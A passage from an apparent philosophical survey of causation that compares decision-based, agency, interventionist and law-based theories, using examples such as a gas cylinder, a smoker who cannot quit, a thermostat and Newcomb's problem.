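If the set contains a single action, D₁ and D₂ must both be that action, so X[S,D₁] = X[S,D₂] for every variable in every state, and every variable is unresponsive. Heckerman and Shachter point out that the empty set is a set of causes of x if and only if x is unresponsive. Since a set of causes must be as small as possible, no other set qualifies, so nothing has a cause when only one action is available.

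This result follows from the definitions in the 1995 paper, though the paper doesn't state it. The authors come closest to stating it in the later chapter, where they remark that a patient's genotype "has no cause with respect to D" because the physician's decision cannot affect it. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), their first version of the theory, also required an effect to be responsive. Under that version, in a problem with one action, not even the empty set would count as a variable's causes.

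How uncertain the person is makes no difference, because the definition compares actions within a state, not one state with another. A smoker who cannot quit may have no idea whether she will get cancer, but she has only one action, so there is nothing to compare within a state. With two consequences and one action, the formula cᵃ gives only two states. Without the column for quitting, states 1 and 3 are the same, and so are states 2 and 4.

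This result resembles Pearl's remark that causality disappears along with interventions. It isn't quite the definitional claim, which is about causal statements that come without an available set. The smoker who cannot quit has an available set with one member, and it is false that smoking causes cancer with respect to that set.

Heckerman and Shachter include every action the person can choose in the set of decisions. This avoids the conclusion, which a determinist might draw, that nothing ever causes anything because only the action she will in fact take is possible. They do not discuss what else would have to be different, in a deterministic world, for her to choose another action.

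### Bets, genes and gases

The definition also allows a decision to be a cause of an outcome without changing its probability. Suppose you bet on the toss of a fair coin, and the person tossing it doesn't know your bet. In either state, heads or tails, one bet wins and the other loses. Your bet is therefore a cause of whether you win, although your probability of winning is 1/2 whichever way you bet. This will surprise anyone who thinks that causes must change probabilities, but it matches what a loser would say after the toss, that the other bet would have won. Heckerman and Shachter prove that an unresponsive variable is always statistically independent of the decisions. The converse is false, because whether you win is independent of your bet but still responds to it.

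In the same example, whether the coin matches your bet and whether you win are causes of each other with respect to the bet, because neither can change without the other. This changes if the tosser may cheat, so that you lose even when you match. In a state where he cheats, changing your bet changes whether you match but not whether you win, so winning is no longer a cause of matching, though matching is still a cause of winning.

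The definition has a more troubling result when a gene affects both how patients react to advice and how they react to treatment. The physician's recommendation cannot alter the gene, so the gene is unresponsive to it, and Heckerman and Shachter prove that a chance variable can be among the causes of something only if it is responsive. The proof uses the requirement that a set of causes contain nothing superfluous. In any given state, an unresponsive variable has the same value under every action, so holding it fixed rules nothing out, and we could drop it from the set. The gene is therefore not a cause of anything with respect to the recommendation. But if the physician could also alter the gene with retroviral therapy, the recommendation and the gene together would be causes of whether the patient takes the treatment.

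The companion paper *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (1995) presents this as an advantage. If we can do nothing about a patient's genotype, there is little point in working out whether it causes recovery. A physician might still want to test for the gene before prescribing, but for that she only needs to know that the gene and recovery are correlated.

Their last case is a gas in a cylinder that exchanges no heat with its surroundings. If the top of the cylinder moves freely, we can put weights on it, and the pressure causes the volume with respect to the choice of weights. If we instead fix the top at a height we choose, the volume causes the pressure with respect to the choice of height. It is physically impossible to make both decisions at once, so no available set of decisions contains an independent intervention on each variable.

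The definition of cause does not give these arrows their direction, however. With a given amount of gas in the cylinder, each weight produces a different volume, so the pressure cannot change unless the volume changes too. The definition therefore also makes the volume a cause of the pressure with respect to the weights, just as winning was a cause of matching. The same is true of voltage and current for a technician who has only a knob. The pressure is different from the volume because a given weight produces the same pressure however much gas there is, while the volume depends on the amount of gas. The definition would reflect this difference only if there were another option that changed one of the two and not the other.

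### Stolen money

Heckerman and Shachter thought that earlier theories, including Pearl's, assumed too much. Pearl treats as basic the idea of an *atomic intervention*, which forces one variable to take a value and affects others only through it. Heckerman and Shachter imagine studying how wealth affects happiness by giving someone a large sum of stolen money and telling him that it is stolen. The gift is an atomic intervention on his wealth if he doesn't care where his money comes from. But if he is like most people, it also affects his happiness directly, so it isn't atomic. We therefore can't tell whether the gift is an atomic intervention until we know whether it affects his happiness other than through his wealth, which is the kind of question that interventions were supposed to help us answer.

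Medicine has the same problem. A physician who secretly gives a patient a drug intervenes only on whether the patient takes it, provided that the drug really works. If all the drug's benefit comes from the placebo effect, the secrecy itself affects the cure. Paying the patient a small sum to take the drug may not affect the cure in any other way, but the patient could spend a large sum on better health care. In the later chapter, Shachter and Heckerman give the example of a wish on a monkey's paw that brings wealth but also affects the family's safety.

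They solve this by defining such interventions. A decision is a *direct intervention* on X if X is responsive to it and every other chance variable is unresponsive to it in states limited by X. An *atomic intervention* is a direct intervention on a single variable that can set that variable to any of its values or leave it alone. Suppose D contains exactly one atomic intervention for each chance variable and nothing else, and suppose each variable's parents in a graph, together with the intervention on it, are its causes. They prove that the variables then obey structural equations of Pearl's kind.

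These equations replace Pearl's random disturbances with variables that describe how things would respond, such as whether the patient is a complier or a defier. Pearl's version requires more of these descriptions because it includes an intervention on every variable. If we add a gene with two forms to the medical example, Pearl's version must describe how the patient would respond to each recommendation with each form of the gene, including the form he doesn't have. That requires 31 probabilities. Heckerman and Shachter's version requires 13, because it doesn't describe how he would respond with the other form.

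Whether the definition removes the circularity in the stolen money example depends on which comparisons are available. Suppose the person is certain to be poor without the gift and certain to be rich with it. Then there is no case in which his happiness changes while his wealth stays the same, so the gift counts as a direct intervention on his wealth, however guilty he feels. The test detects his guilt only if he might have been rich without the gift, or if the options include a way of making him rich honestly.

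A more general worry is that, to fill in a table of states, the decision maker must already know, or at least have opinions about, what would happen under each action. This looks like causal knowledge. Heckerman and Shachter explicitly assume that people find such questions easy to answer, and they report that in their experience decision makers do. Their definition uses only facts about what would happen under different actions to explain what it is for one chance variable to cause another, but it does not explain what makes those facts true.

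### Decisions that nobody could make

The gene was not a cause of the cure because the physician could not alter it. But Heckerman and Shachter also say that decisions need not be "implementable in practice or at all". To ask whether a gene causes a cure, we can imagine a therapy that alters it, whether or not one exists, as long as we say which therapy we mean.

This concession might make the relativity trivial. If we may imagine any decision, we can imagine an atomic intervention on every variable. We could then call something a cause, without qualification, if it is a cause with respect to the complete set of these interventions. We would need "with respect to D" only as a reminder to be precise about which change we had in mind.

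The example of gender fits this reading well. The operation changes a person's anatomy, and the microsurgery changes her chromosomes. If we replace "gender" with these two variables, the chromosomes alone are a cause of breast cancer with respect to both decisions together, while the anatomy alone is not. The original statement seemed incomplete without a decision mainly because "gender" referred to both variables.

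The gas is harder because the complete list does not exist. We could put all the weights and all the heights on one list and have the experimenter pick a single option, but each pressure would still go with exactly one volume, so the two variables would cause each other. A critic can reply that a cylinder with a free top and one with a fixed top are different physical systems, just as the two electrical supplies are. On that view, an observer could find the direction of causation by examining the apparatus.

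Changing the set of decisions can change what counts as a cause even when everyone agrees on what the variables mean, so the relativity is more than a demand to define the variables precisely. But causes are then relative to a set of possible changes, and if that set includes therapies nobody could perform, it doesn't have to come from an agent's abilities. Similarly, the boiling point of water depends on pressure but not on who is boiling the water.

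Heckerman and Shachter connect causes more closely with agents when they discuss the benefit of recognizing causes. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality* they write that "unless we can intervene, recognition of causality has no benefit". This claim is about usefulness, and it could be true even if causal statements had definite truth values without any agent.

The same paper also makes causes depend on the decision maker through her beliefs. One person may think that smoking causes lung cancer, while another thinks that a gene causes the cancer and also affects how much people enjoy smoking. The paper calls both of them "correct" if they act consistently with their beliefs. This is a reasonable account of what each of them means, but a definition based on belief doesn't determine which of them is right about the world.

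### A choice that covers every variable

In *Causality: a Decision-Theoretic Foundation* (first circulated in 2017), the economist Pablo Schenone (2020) develops a theory in which the list of interventions is always complete. He also starts from Savage, but his decision maker makes two choices. She first chooses which variables to set, and to what values, and leaves the rest to nature. Schenone calls this an intervention policy, although it is a fixed list of settings that does not respond to anything she observes. She then chooses among bets on the variables she left alone.

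Schenone gives the example of an econometrician, Alex, who is studying the ability, education and lifetime earnings of a Mr Kane. One bet pays Alex a dollar if Kane earns more than $100,000 a year and costs her a dollar if he doesn't, and another does the reverse. If Alex observes that Kane chose to get a degree, she may take this as evidence of ability and bet on high earnings. If she forces him to get one, she learns nothing about his ability from the degree, and she may bet the other way. The bets she prefers show her beliefs. Schenone says that one variable *causes* another if changing the first affects her beliefs about the second while she holds every other variable at fixed values.

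Schenone then gives some conditions that her preferences ought to satisfy. As background, he assumes among other things that she has well-defined probabilities after each intervention, that no combination of values has probability zero, and that the model leaves out no variable through which two others might be connected. Three axioms then link causes with evidence:

1. In any group of variables, at least one has no cause within the group.
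2. Each cause carries information about its effect that the other causes do not provide.
3. If neither of two variables causes the other, they are statistically independent once we know the causes of both.

Given the background assumptions, Schenone proves that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if a graph without cycles represents those preferences. This graph is unique, and its arrows run from cause to effect in his sense. A fourth axiom says that once we know the values of all of a variable's causes, it doesn't matter whether we observed those values or set them. With this axiom, the agent's beliefs after an intervention match those given by Pearl's do-notation. Schenone concludes that accepting causal graphs does not commit anyone to Pearl's way of calculating with them.

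Both theories begin with choices, but they disagree on several of the examples. Schenone's decision maker can set every variable, so a gene is never ruled out as a cause for lack of a therapy, and the case with only one action never arises. He also counts only direct causes. If ability affects earnings only through education, then ability does not cause earnings once education is held fixed, and he calls it an indirect cause. Heckerman and Shachter would count both the recommendation and the treatment as causes of a cure, although the recommendation works through the treatment. For the bet on the coin, Schenone's answer depends on whether the coin is in the model. If it isn't, changing the bet leaves the probability of winning at 1/2, so the bet is not a cause. If we add the coin, and a small chance that someone pays out the wrong bet so that no combination is impossible, then the bet is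 a cause.

The first axiom excludes variables that cause each other. Schenone defends it by arguing that such variables are not logically independent. Speed, distance and time, for instance, form a circle only because we define speed in terms of the other two, so a good model would leave speed out. This argument works for the coin, since in the original bet winning is another name for matching. It is less convincing for the gas, because nobody defines pressure in terms of volume. A physical law connects them, and each can be set while the other adjusts. His treatment of prices and quantities in a market suggests a better reply. Today's price affects today's quantity, which affects tomorrow's price, and the apparent circle is the point at which the process settles. Someone could try to describe the gas moment by moment too, but would then have to find the direction of causation in how the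 top of the cylinder moves.

Schenone removes the relativity to an available set by completing the list, though his causes still depend on one person's beliefs. Other theorists have since derived causal beliefs from choices in different ways. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) represents a person's causal beliefs by a graph that accounts for the actions she chooses after seeing a set of data. In *Subjective Causality* (2024), Halpern and Piermont recover structural equations like Pearl's from preferences among interventions. Suppose that, in a given situation, a central banker doesn't mind whether she only raises interest rates or raises them and also fixes unemployment at 6 per cent. Halpern and Piermont take this to mean, roughly, that she expects the rise alone to bring unemployment to 6 per cent.

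Unlike Schenone, Halpern and Piermont do not let the decision maker set every variable. She cannot set those whose values come from outside the model, and which variables these are depends on the decision. The Federal Reserve can set the interest rate, while a company considering a loan has to take the rate as given, although it can decide to borrow only if the rate is 5 per cent. Schenone made the available set complete, but here it is incomplete again, because the modeller has to decide which variables the decision maker can set before asking about her preferences.

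## Whether causes depend on agents: agency theories and their rivals

A list of alternatives can determine which causal claims are true, but nothing so far shows that the list has to come from an agent. Agency theorists try to show that it must. They hold that people have the idea of a cause because they act, and that no account of causes can omit action.

### Causes as means

The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price set out the best-known agency theory in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them, A causes B if and only if bringing about A "would be an effective means by which a free agent could bring ..." B. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), Price recalls that they credited the idea to R. G. Collingwood in 1940, Douglas Gasking in "Causation and Recipes" (1955) and Georg Henrik von Wright in the 1970s, and tentatively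 to Frank Ramsey in 1929.

Menzies and Price explain "effective means" in terms of probability. Suppose an agent chose to make A happen, as a free act with no earlier history behind it. On their account, A causes B if B would then be more probable than it is without that supposition. Atmospheric pressure drops before a storm, and so does a barometer's needle, so a low reading is good evidence of a storm. But if someone freely pushed the needle down, a storm would be no more likely than before, so the reading doesn't cause the storm.

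Menzies and Price compare causation to colour, as the title of their paper suggests. On one familiar theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. On this theory, sunsets could still be red before anything had eyes, because we apply our present standard to the distant past. Menzies and Price argue that we likewise explain the concept of a cause by reference to agents, but can apply it to worlds without any.

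Menzies and Price's definition mentions *a* free agent, who need not be the person making the claim. A smoker who cannot quit can truly say that smoking causes cancer, because quitting would be an effective means of avoiding cancer for someone free to do it. Under Heckerman and Shachter's definition, however, nothing has a cause with respect to the smoker's one available action. The troublesome case for Menzies and Price is a being that could never act. They borrow Michael Dummett's example of trees that can think but cannot act. Such trees would lack the concept of a cause, although we could still describe their world in causal terms. So Menzies and Price's theory makes causes depend on agency in general, not on any particular agent's available set.

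### Explaining causes by causes

To bring something about is to cause it, so the definition seems circular. Menzies and Price replied that we can learn what "looks red" means from samples, without already having a colour concept. Similarly, we have all achieved one thing by doing another from an early age, and those experiences can teach us directly what "bringing about" means.

Price now thinks that they needed this reply only because they had asked the wrong question. He concedes that if we ask what a world must contain for there to be causes, and answer "agents", we have assumed a special case of what we were looking for. He would rather ask why creatures like us came to talk about causes, a project he calls philosophical anthropology. An anthropologist may describe our ancestors' actions in causal terms, as long as the ancestors didn't need those terms themselves. The ancestors must have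 been agents, whether or not they thought of themselves that way.

This removes the circularity by no longer trying to say what causes are. Someone who asks what makes it true that a larger resistor would have reduced the current learns only why people ask such questions. Price expects this objection and defends his approach to philosophy at length in other work.

### Earthquakes, ravens and the early universe

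Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price reject appealing to an ideal agent who could. They answer instead that when we can use one event to bring about another, we can do so because of intrinsic, non-causal features of the situation. If the friction and the earthquake share those features with events we can manipulate, such as those in a seismologist's simulation, we may infer that the friction and the earthquake are causally related too.

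Small models, however, often resemble the real thing only on the surface. A process that hardly matters in a laboratory tank may dominate at the scale of a continent. The encyclopedia entry argues that the model has to share the *causal* processes of the real thing, in which case the theory again explains causes by causes. It is just as hard to imagine an agent intervening in the very early universe, which was too hot even for atoms, so it is unclear what we should picture when we ask what would have happened if someone had changed something there.

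Price's anthropology is less exposed to this objection because he no longer needs the resemblance to be free of causal notions. He only has to explain how people came to extend a concept they first used for things within their reach. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) challenges even this explanation, arguing that our experience of agency cannot account for all the conditions under which we make causal claims.

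Some statisticians set a stricter limit. The slogan "no causation without manipulation" is associated with Paul Holland, who with Donald Rubin thought that we must be able, in principle, to manipulate a cause. On the encyclopedia's sympathetic reading, this allows causes that are merely out of reach, such as the moon's pull on the tides, but excludes those for which we have no clear idea of what a manipulation would be. Holland and Rubin exclude race and gender, among other things, and some epidemiologists have similar doubts about obesity. The entry adds the example of a variable with the values lizard, kitten and raven. Since we have no idea what it would be to change a raven into a kitten, being a raven does not cause anything to be black. We should look instead at the genes and biochemical pathways that produce the pigment, which we know how to alter.

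On this reading, the slogan has little to do with anyone's abilities. Whether we can make sense of changing a raven into a kitten doesn't depend on who is present or what equipment they have.

### Agents who would disagree

Menzies and Price thought that even if causes depend on agents, agents with different abilities would still agree about what causes what. People with stronger arms or better tools can do more, but weaker people will arrive at the same causal relations by reasoning from similar cases. Popa (2016) gives a related defense of the agency view in *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity*, arguing that the truth values of causal claims do not vary arbitrarily if all agents share the same perspective.

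Price has since moved away from this answer. In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), he argues that creatures in other circumstances could apply the same causal concepts to different things. In one example, agents live in a part of the universe where entropy increases in the opposite direction of time. Our future would be their past, and they would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects.

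He compares this to the word "foreigner". People on both sides of a border use it with the same meaning, but each group applies it to the other. Foreigners are real, and we can count them and make mistakes about them. But neither group is wrong to call the other foreign, so being foreign is less objective than it seems to people who have never travelled.

Price traces the disagreement to the structure of deliberation. Anyone deciding what to do treats some matters as open to her choice and everything else as fixed. She must treat anything she could know before choosing as fixed, because she cannot take herself both to know something and to be able to decide it. When she acts, something that was open becomes fixed. Time-reversed agents would divide the open from the fixed differently than we do, and ordinary people also divide them differently from one another. When a patient dies for lack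 of antibiotics, we don't blame a stranger in a distant city who could have saved the patient by bringing some, because we normally treat what distant strangers do as fixed. A speaker who treated it as open would count the stranger's failure to bring antibiotics as another cause of the death.

This example is weaker than the one about reversed agents. Two people who disagree about the stranger can agree on everything that would have happened if he had come, and differ only over whether his absence is worth mentioning. James Woodward, one of the agency theory's main critics, accepts that causal claims are slightly subjective because they depend on judgments about which possibilities to take seriously, and adds that other theories will find this hard to avoid.

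In *How do causes depend on us?*, Ismael (2016) distinguishes three ways concepts can depend on their users. She thinks Price's arguments support only the first, which she calls pragmatic, and says this separates causes from Price's favourite examples of perspectival concepts. One way to understand the difference is that our needs explain why we have a concept of causes, while the word "foreigner" picks out different people depending on who says it. DeWitt goes further, holding that human concerns help identify which relation we call causal but that the relation itself is objective. He argues that Ismael's view is compatible with this.

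### What a decision is evidence for

Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, begins with the usefulness of causes, which she thinks other theories take for granted. Lewis, for example, gave standards for comparing possible worlds. A man using different standards might say that he would float if he jumped out of a window, and she thinks we should be able to say more than that his standards are unusual.

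She proposes that A causes B if and only if an agent's deciding on A, in proper deliberation and for the sake of B, would be good evidence of B. If Tamsin wonders whether to take an umbrella, she needs to know whether deciding to take it would be a good reason to expect to stay dry. The same test works in a laboratory. Physicists who fired electrons at a left-handed form of the molecule bromocamphor found that it was more likely to react with right-handed electrons. A physicist's decision to use right-handed electrons is therefore good evidence of a larger current from the reaction, so the handedness of the electrons is a cause of the current.

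Fernandes also uses decisions to explain why causes come before their effects. She argues that when agents deliberate properly, their decisions are never evidence for anything in the past that they might want to bring about. She traces this to entropy and to differences between our evidence about the past and our evidence about the future.

The definition is about what *would* be the case if an agent were deliberating, so it allows for causal relations even for a technician who can only read the meters on a sealed circuit and has no decision for which she needs them. Fernandes does not say whether causal relations are anything more than these relations of evidence, and she presents her view as a middle way between agent-based theories and accounts that leave agents out. A philosopher who believes that causes exist independently of agents could accept her test as a good way to find them.

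### The match that one person can strike

Another argument that causes depend on agents starts from Karl Popper's view that a scientific hypothesis must be open to refutation. One such hypothesis is that if a match is struck, it lights immediately. A person who can adopt the policy of striking the match will find out if the hypothesis is false, but a person who is unable to strike it cannot carry out the test. If hypotheses get their definite content from what would refute them, then causal hypotheses get theirs from what an agent could do.

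The same reasoning applies to the laws of physics. Suppose an agent can drop an object from any height in a laboratory and read a camera's record of the fall. She can test, to the camera's precision, whether gravity is constant for drops in that laboratory, but not whether it is constant everywhere.

This argument comes closer to the definitional claim than Menzies and Price do, because it makes the content of a hypothesis depend on what a particular agent can do. Someone with only one available action could refute claims about what follows that action, but not claims about the alternatives. "Striking the match lights it" would then mean something definite to a woman with her hands free, but not to a man in handcuffs beside her. This is hard to believe, since the two could argue about whether the claim is true. The man could also watch her strike the match and see that it doesn't light, which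 would refute the hypothesis just as well as striking it himself. But he doesn't control the test, so if she strikes only damp matches, he may draw the wrong conclusion and be unable to check it.

A defender can reply that a whole scientific community can count as an agent, so the tester need not be one person. This saves the handcuffed man's hypothesis, but only by making its content depend on what someone could do.

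### Interventions without agents

Woodward accepts that people developed the notion of a cause because they could change some things by changing others. But he thinks agency theorists are wrong to put free action into the definition. An experimenter could look at the atmospheric pressure and freely choose to set the barometer to match it. Low readings would still go with storms, even though the barometer causes none of them. The experiment would work if she set the needle by tossing a coin. Whether it works depends on the causal history of her act, which has no special connection to freedom.

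His replacement, which he developed in *Making Things Happen* (2003), is a definition of an intervention that mentions only causes. To find out whether X causes Y, he considers a process I that changes X and meets four conditions:

1. I alone determines X, which no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. I is not an effect of anything that affects Y by such a route.
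4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A cat that knocks a barometer's needle down can satisfy all four conditions for an intervention. A branch that the approaching storm blows onto the barometer would violate the third, because the storm also brings the rain. Neither case involves a person's choice.

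This definition is circular too, since all four conditions mention causes. Woodward argues that the circularity is harmless because we can check the conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y. Other theories also reject some of the definition's consequences. For example, it counts a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of the plant's death, while theories that require energy or momentum to pass from cause to effect do not.

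On this account, a relation between X and Y remains causal even if we cannot manipulate X or do not exist. Woodward thinks any other view would give people "god-like powers" to create connections by wanting to use them. Whether an agent has alternatives therefore doesn't affect what causes what. In the sealed circuit, the voltage causes the current because of what would happen if something changed the voltage in the right way.

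The definition still requires a decision about which changes are possible. Any physical process that moved the moon might have to involve another massive body, which would pull on the seas directly and so violate the second condition. Woodward answers that it is enough that we can work out from Newton's theory what would happen to the tides if only the moon's pull changed. Under a looser rule, we could set any variable in the equations to any value, whether or not we can make sense of how it got there. The choice of rule matters in physics. A conservation law links the spins of certain pairs of distant particles, so under the looser rule one measurement result seems to cause the other. Most physicists disagree, because nobody could use one result to influence the other. Woodward has thus replaced the agent's available set with a set of admissible changes, and what causes what still depends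 on which changes that set includes.

As in the two-bit universe, the laws of motion alone do not supply this set. In *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, Ismael says that human actions are an important class of interventions because deliberate action often breaks the link between a variable and its earlier causes.

Fernandes thinks Woodward needs to argue that people's decisions usually meet his conditions for an intervention. If they did not, it would be unclear why people should care what happens when something else meets those conditions.

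### Laws with independent inputs

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, denies that actions are generally interventions. He imagines a parent deciding whether to send a child to an expensive school. Rich parents are more likely to choose one, and their children do better in exams whichever school they attend. Suppose that 80 of 100 rich families and 20 of 100 poor families choose the expensive school, and that the school raises a rich child's chance of passing from 80 to 90 per cent and a poor child's from 50 to 60 per cent. Then 84 per cent of children at the expensive school pass, compared with 56 per cent elsewhere, a gap of 28 percentage points, although the school raises each child's chance by only 10.

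We find the 10 points by comparing rich families with rich families and poor with poor. A parent choosing a school needs that figure, but someone who only wants to predict a child's result from the school chosen can use the misleading one. Papineau concludes that theories that explain causes by rational action reverse the correct order, because we have to know what causes what before we can say that a rational action is one that causally promotes the desired result. The example also shows why Fernandes needs the word "proper", since deciding on the expensive school is evidence of wealth, and so of good results. She could reply that a parent who already knows her own wealth learns nothing about it from her decision.

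Papineau wants to define causes without mentioning either agents or causes. In his main example, weight (W) and anxiety (A) are statistically independent of each other and both affect blood pressure (H):

W = e₁
A = e₂
H = aW + bA + e₃

Here a and b are constants, and the e terms stand for the small-scale details that determine whatever the larger quantities leave open. We can rearrange the equations so that H comes first and W and A each depend on H, and the new equations will fit the same facts. But if the original e terms were independent, the new ones will not be. Papineau claims that X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a series of deterministic laws, ordered like the first set, with independent inputs.

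The asymmetry is easier to see with coins. Suppose two independent fair coins determine whether W and A are each 0 or 1, and H = W + A. If we start from H instead, then whenever H is 1, exactly one of W and A must be 1. The processes that determine W and A must then be coordinated, so they are not independent.

Papineau points out that standard explanations of thermodynamic processes such as melting also rely on independent microscopic starting conditions, which suggests that structures of this kind are everywhere. His thesis handles the barometer better than an appeal to entropy alone. The barometer falls before the rain, but the rain does not descend from it, because both descend from the atmospheric pressure. The thesis also gives him an answer to Russell. Causes depend on large-scale quantities, so we should expect a description that contains only fundamental physics to leave them out.

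However, the thesis as stated counts too many things as causes. In the coin example, we could let H come first, with the right probabilities for 0, 1 and 2. If H is 1, we toss a coin to determine W, and in every case we let A = H − W. This gives the same statistics, with independent inputs and no circles, but now H counts as a cause of W. Papineau knows that people can contrive structures that do not match the real causes. He would exclude some because they are not genuine laws, some because they do not fit into larger structures of the same kind, and others because they mix large-scale and small-scale quantities. His case against the agency theorists depends on whether he can apply these restrictions without first deciding what causes what.

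If he can, an agent with no alternatives poses no problem for his account. Smoking causes cancer because of how the laws and their inputs are arranged, even for a smoker who cannot quit. She has no choice that this fact could guide, and the correlation alone would be enough for her to predict her own future.

### Visitors from a reversed region

Menzies and Price, Fernandes, Woodward and Papineau all accept that there are causes where nobody can act, and none of them holds that a causal claim is false because the person making it has no alternatives. They disagree about whether facts that don't involve agents are enough to determine the direction of causation. Price's example of reversed agents shows this disagreement more clearly than the earthquake example does.

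Suppose some of these agents could observe our part of the universe, and said that a window's breaking caused the stone to fly towards it. Price thinks there is no objective sense in which we would be right and they would be wrong. He turns Woodward's remark about god-like powers against the objectivist, who he says gives the human point of view a privilege it lacks. On Papineau's account, the agents would be wrong about our region, because which inputs are independent here does not depend on who is looking. If the independence runs the other way where they live, we would be wrong to impose our causal direction there.

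Price can answer that the visitors may recognise the same independent inputs and still use "cause" for the relation that runs the other way, because they make decisions in that direction. The two sides would then agree about the physical asymmetry but disagree about whether it or the decision-maker's standpoint determines what "cause" means. Papineau has the better case for the causes that scientists look for in statistics, provided that he can rule out the contrived structures. Even if Price is right about the visitors, it doesn't follow that causes vary with the available sets of ordinary people. A technician with a box of resistors and one without any make decisions in the same direction of time, and they can both be right that the voltage causes the current.

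## Why the comparison is between policies and not single actions

Most of the options so far have been single actions, such as turning a knob or swapping a resistor. But people usually act in response to something they have observed, so their actions are evidence of what they observed. Comparing whole policies is one way to separate the effect of an action from the reasons for it. In most situations this gives the same result as comparing actions carefully, but not when something in the world responds to the agent's policy before she acts.

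### Actions that carry information

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic whose records make the worse of two treatments look better, much as the hypertension patients' survival rates favoured a drug that did more harm than good. Physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth of their patients and B to everyone else. A would cure the youngest 40 per cent of all patients, and B would cure fewer, say the youngest 30 per cent. Neither treatment cures anyone in the oldest fifth, so the records show no recoveries on A and a 37.5 per cent recovery rate on B.

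The mathematics shows where the records go wrong. Let s be what the agent observes, x her action and y the outcome, and let π(x | s) be the probability that policy π chooses x after s. If the policy responds to nothing except s, the distribution of outcomes under the policy is

P(y; π) = Σₛ P(s) Σₓ π(x | s) P(y | s, do(x)).

If someone sets the action to x whatever the observation, the distribution is

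P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(s) P(y | s, do(x)).

Among the cases in which the policy happened to choose x, it is

P(y | x; π) = Σₛ P(s | x; π) P(y | s, do(x)).

The last two formulas differ only in their weights. The formula for setting the action weights each observation by its frequency in the whole population, while the formula for the records uses its frequency among the cases in which the policy chose x. At the clinic, s is the patient's age, and the records on A contain only old people. The two sets of weights are the same if the policy ignores s.

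A *policy intervention*, written do(π), replaces the rule that chooses the action and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting the action to a constant is the special case in which the new rule picks the same action whatever is observed. So even an experiment on a single action compares policies. If one trial gives everyone A and another gives everyone B, each replaces the physicians' rule with a different constant rule.

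### The thermostat

A thermostat makes causes even harder to detect. Suppose the outdoor temperature O is either 0 or 10 degrees and the heating adds F degrees, so the room temperature is T = O + F. A thermostat set to 20 follows the policy F = 20 − O. It adds 20 degrees on a cold day and 10 on a mild one, so the room is always at 20. Someone who kept records for a whole winter would find no relation between the room temperature and either the heating or the weather.

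| What changes | What stays the same | Result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, from cold to mild | Setting at 20 | F falls from 20 to 10, T stays at 20 | The weather affects the heating |
| Setting, from 20 to 18 | Weather | F falls by 2, T falls to 18 | The setting affects the room temperature |
| Heating, from 20 to 10, by hand | Cold weather | T falls from 20 to 10 | The heating affects the room temperature |
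| Weather, from cold to mild | Heating fixed at 10 by hand | T rises from 10 to 20 | The weather affects the room temperature |

The winter's records contain only the first comparison. For the others, someone has to replace the thermostat's policy, either with a different setting or with a constant amount of heat. The first and last rows describe the weather's effect under two different policies, so they can differ on whether the weather matters without contradicting each other.

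Nothing in this example makes policies more basic than actions. To predict the effect of a new setting, we need to know only how common each kind of weather is and what each amount of heat does in that weather. Those facts are the same whichever policy the thermostat follows. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, prove a general result of this kind for an agent who alternates between acting and observing. Her next observation has the same probability whether we intervene on her next action alone or on every action her policy prescribes from now on. The proof assumes that causes come before their effects, so actions she takes after that observation cannot influence it.

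### Newcomb's problem with two available sets

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one. The transparent box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if he expected her to take that box alone. Philosophers have never agreed on what she should do. Everitt and his co-authors cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

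Heckerman and Shachter's definition of a cause gives two answers about the opaque box, depending on the available set. Suppose first that the set contains the two actions open to the agent after the predictor has filled the boxes. The state of the world then includes the opaque box's contents.

| State | She takes one box | She takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
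| Opaque box empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Within each state, the opaque box has the same content whatever the agent does, so she does not cause the million to be there. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either state.

Now suppose she chooses between two policies, taking one box and taking both, before the predictor examines her. The content of the box may depend on her choice, so it can no longer be part of the state. The state has to include instead how the predictor would respond to each policy.

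| State | Her policy is to take one box | Her policy is to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor reads her correctly | Full | Empty |
| Predictor always expects one box | Full | Full |
| Predictor always expects both | Empty | Empty |
| Predictor reads her wrongly | Empty | Full |

The content is now responsive, because it differs between the two policies in the first and last states. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate about each policy, the first state has a probability of at least 98 per cent.

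The main decision theories use these facts differently. Causal decision theory considers what her action would bring about. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. A policy-based theory considers what each policy would bring about. If p is her probability that the opaque box is full, the expected payoffs are:

| Theory | One box | Both boxes |
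|---|---|---|
| Causal | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Policy-based | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The last two rows agree for different reasons. On the evidential theory, taking one box is a sign that the million is there, whereas on the policy-based theory, adopting the policy of taking one box causes the million to be put there.

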